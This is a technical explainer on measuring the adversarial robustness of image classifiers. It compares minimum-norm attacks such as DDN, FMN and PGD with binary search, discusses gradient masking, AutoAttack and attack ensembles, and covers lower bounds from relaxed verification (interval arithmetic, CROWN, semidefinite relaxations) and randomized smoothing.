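*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts its attack far from $x$, at an image the classifier already gets wrong, and then follows the boundary towards $x$. At each step, the attack linearises the boundary at the current image and moves a short distance along it, to the point nearest to $x$. Gradients are most likely to be reliable close to the boundary, and the attack stays there throughout. A related attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reaches the boundary quickly from $x$, then reduces the perturbation while moving along it.

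Such a walk ends at the point nearest $x$ on the stretch of boundary where it began, but another stretch may be closer. If the walk runs out of steps, the bound is the distance from $x$ to where it stopped, which may be large. Brendel and colleagues tuned every attack in their comparison and found that theirs did better in almost all cases. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran the Foolbox version with its default settings, and it found failures for only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 inputs, depending on the norm. They also found that the original code crashes unless every image in a batch has a misclassified starting point.

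### Changing the radius during the search

Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), by Rony and colleagues, dispenses with the penalty weight. It takes a gradient step to raise the classifier's loss and projects the result onto a sphere of radius ε around $x$. Then it changes the radius:

$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_k & \text{if } x_k \text{ fails} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

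The gradient sets the direction of δ, and the rule sets its size. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends the method to the other norms. As Scionis and colleagues describe it, FMN keeps the best perturbation so far, shrinks the radius towards that perturbation's size after a success, and expands the radius after a failure.

With a fixed γ of 5%, the radius in the two-pixel example would eventually oscillate around 0.223, and the bound could be a few per cent too large. Reducing γ during the run removes most of this error. On a real network, the search direction matters more. If the search heads toward a distant part of the failure region, it finds no failure at the smaller radii, so the radius grows until the search reaches that part.

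### A fixed-radius attack inside a binary search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for any failure within a fixed radius ε. Its ℓ∞ version, which Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, analyse in detail, repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y)\right)$$

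where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, α is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts every change back to at most ε. PGD tries to make the loss as large as possible, so it has no reason to return a perturbation much smaller than ε. A binary search over ε turns it into a minimum-norm attack. In the two-pixel example, an ℓ2 version that searches between 0 and 0.5 would succeed at 0.25, fail at 0.125, 0.188 and 0.219, and succeed at 0.234. Five runs thus give a bound of 0.234, and each further run halves the remaining interval.

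This procedure assumes that PGD succeeds whenever a failure exists within the radius. If PGD misses the failure at 0.234, the search then tries only larger radii, and the bound stays above 0.234 however many runs follow. PGD often misses failures when it runs for few iterations. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD fools an undefended ImageNet network after a median of three iterations, but that some images take thousands. They also showed that PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a perturbation it has already visited, and then repeats the same cycle forever. Stopping at that point gives the same answer with up to 96% less computation. Once PGD enters a cycle, it will never succeed from that starting point, but a failure may still exist within the radius.

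### Gradient masking

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes no labels, so every input keeps its distance to failure. But the scaling may stop PGD from working on the usual training loss, cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss shrinks exponentially as the true class's lead grows. At a lead of 110, the gradient is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. When a network's gradients are useless to an attack even though failures are nearby, researchers call it gradient masking.

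Defensive distillation, an early defence, worked largely by this mechanism. It made the logits of one network about 80 times larger, and it cut the success rate of attacks at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits directly and succeeded on every image. Their average ℓ2 perturbation for the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10 was 0.36 with the defence and 0.17 without it. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't show how much of the increase was real.

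Croce and Hein give a more extreme example from a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, PGD on cross-entropy left 90.2% of the images correctly classified. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without any adjustment. FAB divides the difference between two logits by the gradient of that difference, so a constant factor in the logits cancels out.

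Ordinary training can cause masking too. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested undefended networks. On a small CIFAR-10 network, PGD at 4/255 left 6.26% of images correctly classified. When they targeted the second most likely class, so that the loss was no longer close to zero, accuracy fell to 0.10%.

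They traced other failures to units that switch on or off as the image changes, which makes the gradient at the starting point misleading. A single-step attack at 8/255 switched 7.7% of one network's ReLU units and 20.6% of its max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. Attacks can also fail because they run for too few iterations. With five PGD iterations, a network trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights) kept 7.11% accuracy, against 0.12% for one trained without it. With 100 iterations, the first network lost this advantage and its accuracy fell below 0.1%.

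Gradient masking loosens an attack's upper bound on the distance to failure, but the bound remains valid because any failing image the attack finds is real. The robust accuracy curve is then too high, and the lower bound on the worst-case failure probability is too low.

### The best result for each input

An attack that gets stuck on one input may do well on another, so evaluators run several and keep the smallest perturbation for each input:

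$$u(x) = \min_{a} \, u_a(x)$$

Each $u_a(x)$ is the size of a perturbation that causes an error, so their minimum $u(x)$ is too. Adding an attack can lower $u(x)$ but never raise it. Suppose one attack finds 0.05 and 0.09 on two inputs and another finds 0.08 and 0.04. Their averages are 0.07 and 0.06, but taking the smaller value for each input gives an average of 0.045, a tighter upper bound than either attack gives alone.

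Cinà and colleagues used this minimum as a yardstick for single attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and put fixed-radius attacks inside a search over ε. Their optimality index compares areas under robust accuracy curves, and in terms of distances it has a simple form. The area under an attack's curve up to a radius $\varepsilon_0$ is the average of its bounds over all inputs, with bounds above $\varepsilon_0$ cut to $\varepsilon_0$. Write $\bar u_a$ for this average, $\bar u_*$ for the average of the best bounds per input, and $\rho_0$ for the ordinary accuracy. Then

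$$\text{optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho_0 \varepsilon_0 - \bar u_a}{\rho_0 \varepsilon_0 - \bar u_*}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest of the best bounds. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best known result on every input, and 0 if it finds no failure within $\varepsilon_0$.

No attack averaged 100% over the networks. On CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 98.4% under ℓ0, 93.2% under ℓ1, 92.9% under ℓ2 and 97.6% under ℓ∞. DDN did best under ℓ2. Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adapts its step size, did best under ℓ∞, although its designers intended it for a fixed radius. The Foolbox version of DeepFool scored 40.6% under ℓ2.

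Scores sometimes varied more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version restarts five times by default, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original APGD scored 36.2%, while a reimplementation with a different default loss scored 95.9%. A published attack bound therefore depends on the implementation as well as the algorithm.

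Bounds can have sizeable errors even when the index is high. Suppose the ordinary accuracy is 0.9, the largest best bound is 1 and the average best bound is 0.1. An index of 99% then allows an average bound of 0.108, which is 8% above the best. Errors on the most fragile inputs hardly affect the index. Reporting 0.02 instead of 0.01 for one input adds only 0.01 to the sum of the bounds, but it halves the rate at which the failure probability grows while the adversary is moving that input.

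### The attack frontier and AutoAttack

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, tests them with AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD with two losses, FAB, and Square, which needs no gradients. It reports only whether it found a failure within one chosen radius. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing AutoAttack with groups of minimum-norm attacks, which bound every input's distance to failure and so give the whole robust accuracy curve.

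Their pool contains seven attacks, including FMN, DDN, ALMA and a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius as it runs. Most can restart from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The attack frontier is the robust accuracy curve obtained by running the entire pool and keeping the smallest perturbation for each input. Running the entire pool takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for ensembles that need less and still come close to the frontier.

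They measured compute in queries, where one query is a forward or backward pass through the network. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly considers raising one attack's allowance, in multiples of 100 queries up to 1,000. It makes the change that raises the average optimality index most per added query, and stops when the total query budget is used up. They saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each contains the smaller ones. Under ℓ∞, for example, the smallest ensemble gives 800 queries to FMN and the other 3,200 to two forms of the new APGD, more than half of them for restarts.

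Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. To get a curve from AutoAttack, they ran it at ten radii per network and joined the results with straight lines. The table gives the results for the 13 held-out networks. Several of the averages and counts are calculated from the paper's figures for individual networks.

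| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's average index | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Ensemble's average index at 4,000 queries | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| at 8,000 | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| at 12,000 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the ensemble's index is at least as high, at 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 9 / 10 / 10 |
| Networks where it finds at least as many failures at the standard radius, at 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 | 2 / 7 / 10 | 13 / 13 / 13 | 4 / 5 / 5 |

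The ensembles clearly improve on AutoAttack under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at the standard radius of 3, and the largest ensemble left 15.5%, so AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 4.8 percentage points. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still better by an average of 0.2 points at the standard radius. The ensembles' small advantage over the whole ℓ∞ curve is less certain, because AutoAttack's curve joins ten points with straight lines. This overstates the area wherever the true curve dips below the lines, which lowers AutoAttack's index.

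The query counts of AutoAttack and the ensembles are hard to compare directly. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it finds a perturbation that the network misclassifies, so at one radius it used from 192 queries per image on the weakest held-out network under ℓ∞ to 6,691 on the strongest. It needs another run for each further radius, while the ensembles cover all radii at once with a fixed number of queries.

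As under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, rankings under ℓ∞ on ImageNet changed with ε, and all ten networks moved by at least two places. Some pairs of networks swap places only beyond the standard radius, so a benchmark at that radius cannot detect the swap. The norm matters even more, since the CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

An index close to 100% means that an ensemble nearly matches its own pool, but it doesn't measure the distance to the true minimum. A pool with a single attack would give that attack a perfect score, however loose its bounds. If all seven attacks missed the same nearby failures, the frontier would be too high and every score would stay the same. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier is an empirical estimate. They also warn that their pool cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients,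 because it contains only gradient-based attacks. Measuring the error of an attack bound requires the exact distance, which solvers can compute only for small networks.

The same limit affects comparisons between networks. To save queries, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new network's curve further. This shows that the new network is less robust than the established one appears to be. But the established network's curve is also only an upper limit, and a better attack might lower it below the new network's. Proving that one network is more robust than another at some radius requires its certified curve to lie above the other's attack curve at that radius.

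## Lower bounds from relaxed verification

A verifier certifies a radius ε by proving that the margin stays positive at every point within ε of $x$. Computing the smallest margin in that ball is as hard as computing $d(x)$, so a relaxed verifier computes a number $\underline{m}(\varepsilon)$ that cannot exceed it:

$$\underline{m}(\varepsilon) \le \min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} m(x')$$

If $\underline{m}(\varepsilon)$ is positive, the ball contains no failure. The verifier increases ε after a successful proof and decreases it after a failed one. The certified bound $l(x)$ is the largest radius at which the proof succeeded. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) explains that each new ε requires recomputing the bounds on every hidden unit, because they all depend on ε.

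### A network with two ReLUs

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, compare relaxations on a network with two inputs and two ReLUs. Subtracting the two ReLUs from 1 gives a margin:

$$m(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Take $x = (0,0)$, measure distance in ℓ∞ and ignore the pixel range. The margin starts at 1, and the classifier fails once the two ReLUs add up to 1. Each ReLU is either on or off, which leaves four cases:

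- Both on: the sum is $2x_1$.
- Only the first on: the sum is $x_1 + x_2$.
- Only the second on: the sum is $x_1 - x_2$.
- Both off: the sum is 0.

If neither input moves by more than ε, none of these exceeds 2ε, and the point (ε, 0) reaches 2ε. The smallest margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, so the exact distance to failure is 1/2. When only $x_2$ moves, the margin is $1 - |x_2|$, so an attack restricted to $x_2$ returns a distance of 1, twice the true distance.

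Checking every case works for two ReLUs, but a network with 1,000 of them can have up to $2^{1000}$ cases. Relaxations avoid this enumeration by allowing some combinations of values that the network cannot produce.

### Interval arithmetic

The relaxation that takes the least computation tracks a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the previous layer's upper limits and negative weights by its lower limits. For the lower limit, it swaps the two sets of limits.

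In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2ε. The margin is at least 1 − 4ε, which certifies a radius of 1/4.

The true minimum is 1 − 2ε. The first ReLU reaches 2ε only if $x_2 = \varepsilon$, and the second only if $x_2 = -\varepsilon$. Interval arithmetic records the range of each unit but ignores that both depend on the same $x_2$. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the ranges soon become far too wide.

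### The triangle relaxation

Write $z$ for the input of a ReLU, $y$ for its output, and $[a, b]$ for a range that contains $z$. If $a \ge 0$ the unit is always on and $y = z$. If $b \le 0$ it is always off and $y = 0$. Neither case needs a relaxation. An unstable unit, with $a < 0 < b$, may be on or off, and the triangle relaxation replaces it with three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{b\,(z - a)}{b - a}$$

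They enclose a triangle with corners at $(a, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(b, b)$, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over the range. The error is largest at $z = 0$, where the ReLU gives 0 and the top edge is at $b|a|/(b + |a|)$. This maximum error grows as the range widens.

With every unstable unit replaced in this way, all the constraints are linear, and minimising the margin becomes a linear program. In the example, the top edge is $y \le z/2 + \varepsilon$ for both units. Adding the two edges gives

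$$y_1 + y_2 \le \frac{(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)}{2} + 2\varepsilon = x_1 + 2\varepsilon \le 3\varepsilon$$

so the certified radius is 1/3. The linear program keeps both units tied to the same $x_2$, which cancels, and this removes half of the interval error. The other half comes from the triangles. At (ε, 0) both ReLUs output ε, but each top edge allows 1.5ε.

The triangles also require a range for every unit. Interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges in the first hidden layer, but the ranges in deeper layers must be bounded separately. Computing the tightest ranges this method can give takes two more linear programs per unit, one for each endpoint.

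### Sending linear bounds backwards

Linear bound propagation avoids the solver. It starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each ReLU with the top edge of its triangle if the ReLU's weight is negative, and with a line below the ReLU if the weight is positive. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the previous layer's outputs, and repeating the substitution layer by layer makes the bound linear in the input. The result has the form $g \cdot x' + h$, and its minimum over the ball is $g \cdot x + h - \varepsilon\|g\|_q$, by the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers.

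Both ReLUs in the example have weight −1. Substituting their top edges gives $1 - x_1 - 2\varepsilon$, whose minimum is $1 - 3\varepsilon$, so the radius is again 1/3. In general, the result can be worse than the linear program's but not better, because the triangle has two lower edges and the backward pass uses a single line in their place.

That line can be $y \ge \alpha z$ for any α between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses $\alpha = b/(b-a)$, which makes the line parallel to the top edge. CROWN, from Zhang and colleagues, uses $\alpha = 1$ if $b \ge |a|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 images per network, each with a random target label, and CROWN's radii were 19% to 26% larger. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average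 ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still less than half a brightness level. CROWN took about 17 seconds per image for that network.

The relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best bound. Suppose the margin were $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, which is never below 1. At (0, 0) the ReLU's input range is symmetric about zero, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1, and the resulting bound, 1 − 2ε, certifies a radius of only 1/2. Fast-Lin's α = 1/2 certifies a radius of 1, and α = 0 certifies every radius.

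A later version, α-CROWN, therefore treats the slopes as variables and improves them by gradient ascent. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any time. It doesn't change the bound in the two-ReLU example, because the proof uses only top edges.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues begin with an exact description of the ReLU:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y\,(y - z) = 0$$

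The last condition forces $y$ to equal 0 or $z$, and it is the only one that isn't convex. The relaxation puts all products of pairs of variables into a matrix and treats each product as a separate variable. The condition then becomes linear, since it only requires the entry for $y^2$ to equal the entry for $yz$. If the entries were actual products of the variables, the matrix would be the outer product of one vector with itself. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, and this leaves a convex problem called a semidefinite program.

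One can picture each variable as a vector whose component along a fixed unit vector is the variable's value. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ become vectors $X_1$ and $X_2$ of length at most ε. The constraints on a ReLU with input vector $Z$ and value $z$ allow an output of at most $(z + \|Z\|)/2$. The sum of the two ReLUs is therefore at most

$$x_1 + \frac{\|X_1 + X_2\| + \|X_1 - X_2\|}{2} \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$$

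with equality when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are perpendicular. The certified radius is $1/(1+\sqrt{2}) = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.414. The remaining error arises because the optimal matrix gives $x_2$ a value of 0 but a square of ε², which no single number can have.

| Method | Largest sum of the two ReLUs | Reported distance | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4ε | 0.25 | 2 too small |
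| Triangle relaxation, linear bound propagation | 3ε | 0.333 | 1.5 too small |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41ε | 0.414 | 1.21 too small |
| Exact | 2ε | 0.5 | none |
| Attack on $x_2$ alone | – | 1 | 2 too large |

For a single ReLU, the triangle is at least as tight as the semidefinite relaxation. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from relations between units, and it grows with the network. Raghunathan and colleagues considered $m$ ReLUs with $d$ inputs, random weights of ±1 and a radius of 1. The linear program's upper bound on the sum of the ReLUs is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite program's is at most a constant times $m\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{m}$ with high probability. For $m = d = n$, these grow as $n^2$ and $n^{1.5}$. Random corners of the box give sums of about $0.4\,n^{1.5}$, so only the semidefinite bound grows at the same rate as the true maximum.

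They also tested three networks for handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, using 1,000 images for each network. The table gives the share of images that PGD fooled and the share that each relaxation did not certify.

| Training method | PGD | Semidefinite | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a bound for the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Training against the linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% |
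| Training on PGD examples | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The first network has a single hidden layer, so its unit ranges were exact and the triangles alone account for the 97%. On a typical input, 75% of its hidden units were unstable, compared with 20% in the network trained against the linear relaxation. The 100% is harder to interpret because that network has four layers and both programs used ranges from interval arithmetic. With tighter ranges, the linear program might have certified some inputs. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about five.

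### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many fast verifiers that looked quite different. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of them solve versions of the same problem. These verifiers keep a range for each unit and relax each activation function separately over its range. For ReLUs, the best relaxation of this kind is the triangle.

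Some of the verifiers work with the dual problem, in which any set of multipliers gives a valid lower bound and the aim is to find the best set. Salman and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem, its dual, and the dual of the unrelaxed problem all have the same optimal value. CROWN, Fast-Lin and a dual method by Wong and Kolter are quick approximate solutions that differ in their choice of α. None of these methods can certify a larger radius than the triangle relaxation with the tightest ranges, which gives 1/3 in the two-ReLU example.

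This limit would matter little if it were close to the true distance. To check whether it is, Salman and colleagues computed it directly with a procedure they call LP-ALL. The procedure solves linear programs to find the range of every hidden unit, layer by layer, and then solves one for each wrong label. A network with 10,000 units needs roughly 100,000 linear programs for ten images. At ten seconds per program, that takes about 11 days on one processor. The experiments ran on 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

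They compared LP-ALL with LP-GREEDY (Wong and Kolter's fast method) and with upper bounds found by searching over the radius with PGD. The networks were trained normally, adversarially on PGD examples, or with certified training, which optimises the certified bound. The table shows average ℓ∞ distances over ten images for some of the networks. The last column is the ratio of the averages.

| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-ALL | PGD | PGD / LP-ALL |
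|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
| | adversarial | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 | 1.8 |
| | certified | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
| Digits, nine hidden layers of 500 units | ordinary | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 2.7 |
| | adversarial | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 2.4 |
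| | adversarial | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 1.4 |
| | certified | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.157 | 2.0 |

In their summary, Salman and colleagues put the PGD bounds at 1.5 to 5 times the certified bounds for digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and below 1.5 times after certified training. For CIFAR-10 the range is 1.5 to 2 times, although the medians for individual networks run from 1.3 to 2.1 with LP-ALL. Solving the relaxation exactly, as LP-ALL does, helped surprisingly little. For the small digit network with ordinary training, it closed only about a tenth of the gap between LP-GREEDY and PGD.

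A ratio of 4.5 could come from a loose relaxation, a weak attack or both. Adversarial training of the nine-layer network multiplied its PGD bound by 2.8 and its LP-ALL bound by 1.7, but we can't determine from these figures alone how much its true distances grew. The averages are also rough because they cover only ten images per network.

A second experiment separates the two errors better. It measured robust error, the share of inputs with a failure within ε, on the whole test set of digits. Besides PGD and LP-ALL, the researchers ran Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver with a one-hour limit. Where the solver ran out of time, it still narrowed the range for the true robust error.

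| Training, ε | PGD (lower limit) | Exact solver | LP-ALL (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% |
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 53.4% | 53.4–94.0% | 98.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.2% | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% |

For the network with ordinary training at 0.02, the relaxation accounts for at least 12.9 of the 16.4 points between PGD and LP-ALL. For the adversarially trained network at 0.1, it accounts for at least 27 of 46 points. At 0.05, the solver left so much unresolved that almost any split of the gap between PGD and the relaxation is possible. After certified training, most of the gap at 0.3 came from PGD, which was off by 2.6 points, while LP-ALL was off by only 0.3. However, this network already misclassified 39% of unperturbed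 digits.

### Relaxing several units together

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of error: relaxing over a box of separate ranges, computing each layer's ranges from the previous layer's, and adding a triangle for every unstable unit. A method can get past the barrier by reducing any of them.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but treats the ReLU and the weighted sum before it as a single function of all its inputs. For the first ReLU in the example, the tightest upper limits are

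$$y_1 \le x_1 + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_1 \le x_2 + \varepsilon$$

The triangle's top edge is the average of these two, so it is never tighter than the smaller one. The second ReLU satisfies $y_2 \le -x_2 + \varepsilon$. Adding this to $y_1 \le x_2 + \varepsilon$ gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 2\varepsilon$, which certifies the exact distance of 1/2. A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a practical verifier adds only those that the current solution violates.

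Multi-neuron relaxations put constraints on several ReLUs jointly. In the example, the pair $(z_1, z_2)$ always satisfies $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2\varepsilon$. This is a diamond with half the area of the square that the two separate ranges describe. The triangles have to allow for the square's corner at (2ε, 2ε), which no input reaches. On the diamond, a tighter joint constraint holds:

$$y_1 + y_2 \le \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + \varepsilon$$

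The triangles have 2ε in place of the final ε. Since $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$, the sum is at most 2ε, and the radius is again exact.

Finding joint constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a heuristic to choose a small set of neurons, computes joint bounds only for those, and uses a single-neuron method for the rest.

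*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that no fixed convex relaxation with finite resources, even one with joint constraints, can keep its error below a given threshold on every ReLU network. To decide every query, a verifier must therefore also split the problem into cases, as branch and bound does. The theorem is about the worst network, so a relaxation may still give tight bounds on a particular one.

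*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which DeepSDP, a related semidefinite relaxation, is exact for single-layer networks.

### Tighter certificates in ℓ2

Linear bound propagation is much weaker under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to giving each ReLU input a separate range, because together these ranges form a box. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ in $n$ dimensions has corners $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from the center, and the linear bounds that replace the ReLUs have to hold at those corners.

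Their method keeps the slopes from bound propagation and improves the constant term with a semidefinite argument. For a single layer of ReLUs and a ball of radius $R$ centred on zero, the constant changes from $-R\|\min(g,0)\|_1$ to $-R\|\min(g,0)\|_2$, where $g$ holds the slopes. The new constant is smaller in magnitude by up to a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The method adds only one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs a matrix with $n^2$ entries.

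The two-ReLU network shows the effect. Its ℓ2 distance to failure is also 1/2, reached at (1/2, 0). For inputs within ℓ2 distance ρ of zero, the pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{2}\rho$. Both slopes are −1/2, so the old constant is $-\sqrt{2}\rho$ and the new one is −ρ. The remaining linear term is at least −ρ, so the margin bound rises from $1 - (1+\sqrt{2})\rho$ to $1 - 2\rho$. This raises the certified radius from 0.414 to 0.5, the exact distance to failure.

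Chiu and colleagues also ran LP-ALL, so their results show how far SDP-CROWN gets past the single-neuron barrier. On a convolutional digit network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, LP-ALL certified 10% of 200 images in about 36 minutes each, and SDP-CROWN certified 81.5% in 12 seconds each. No verifier could exceed 84.5%, the upper bound from PGD attacks. On a small fully connected network, a full semidefinite program certified 53%, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN and a PGD upper bound of 54%, but it was too slow for the other networks.

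All these networks had been retrained to have small Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change with its input. On ordinary networks, SDP-CROWN loses much of its advantage. A linear layer turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the units. If the layer stretches some directions far more than others, the enclosure is much too wide in the tilted ellipsoid's narrow directions.

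*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) fixes part of this by keeping the tilted ellipsoid as a constraint. It also optimises the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. An exact treatment would require a large semidefinite program at each step, so the method replaces the program's matrix condition with a stricter one that is easy to check. This makes the bound somewhat looser, but the proof remains valid.

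The table shows the share of images that each method certified under ℓ2. "Product" is a simple certificate that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. The last column adds branch and bound.

| Network and radius | PGD limit | Product | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 method | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Small Lipschitz constant* | | | | | | |
| Digits, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 81.5% | 84% | 84.5% |
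| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| *No Lipschitz control* | | | | | | |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 0% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

On ConvSmall, the share of inputs certified with branching equals the upper bound from PGD, so robust accuracy at that radius is known exactly. On the last network, the two bounds differ by 14.5 percentage points. These radii are small for CIFAR-10, since 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

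### Networks built for certification

The product certificate computes a radius by dividing the margin by $L$, a limit on how fast the true class's lead can change. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors gives a valid $L$ without relaxing individual units. In the two-ReLU example under ℓ2, both layers have a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$ and the radius is 1/2. Under ℓ∞, both factors are 2, so $L = 4$ and the radius is 1/4, the same as with interval arithmetic.

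The method looks better in this example than it usually would, because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In most networks, consecutive layers stretch different directions the most, but the method multiplies their maximum stretch factors anyway. This is why the method certified nothing on the three networks without Lipschitz control.

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid the problem by design. Some have layers that cannot stretch any direction by a factor above 1, and others keep the product small during training. Their certificates are valid proofs, but only about those networks. A large certified radius for such a network is not a lower bound for an ordinary network trained on the same data, so combining it with attack bounds on the ordinary network does not form a bracket.

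### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier altogether. Given a base network, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base network gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ perturbs the input. If that label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

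where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The method works for networks of any size, because it only needs to run the base network on noisy copies of the image.

The certificate does not bound the base network's distance to failure, because the base network could mislabel a region right next to $x$ that is too small to affect $p$ noticeably. For the bracket to be valid, the attack must therefore also target the smoothed classifier.

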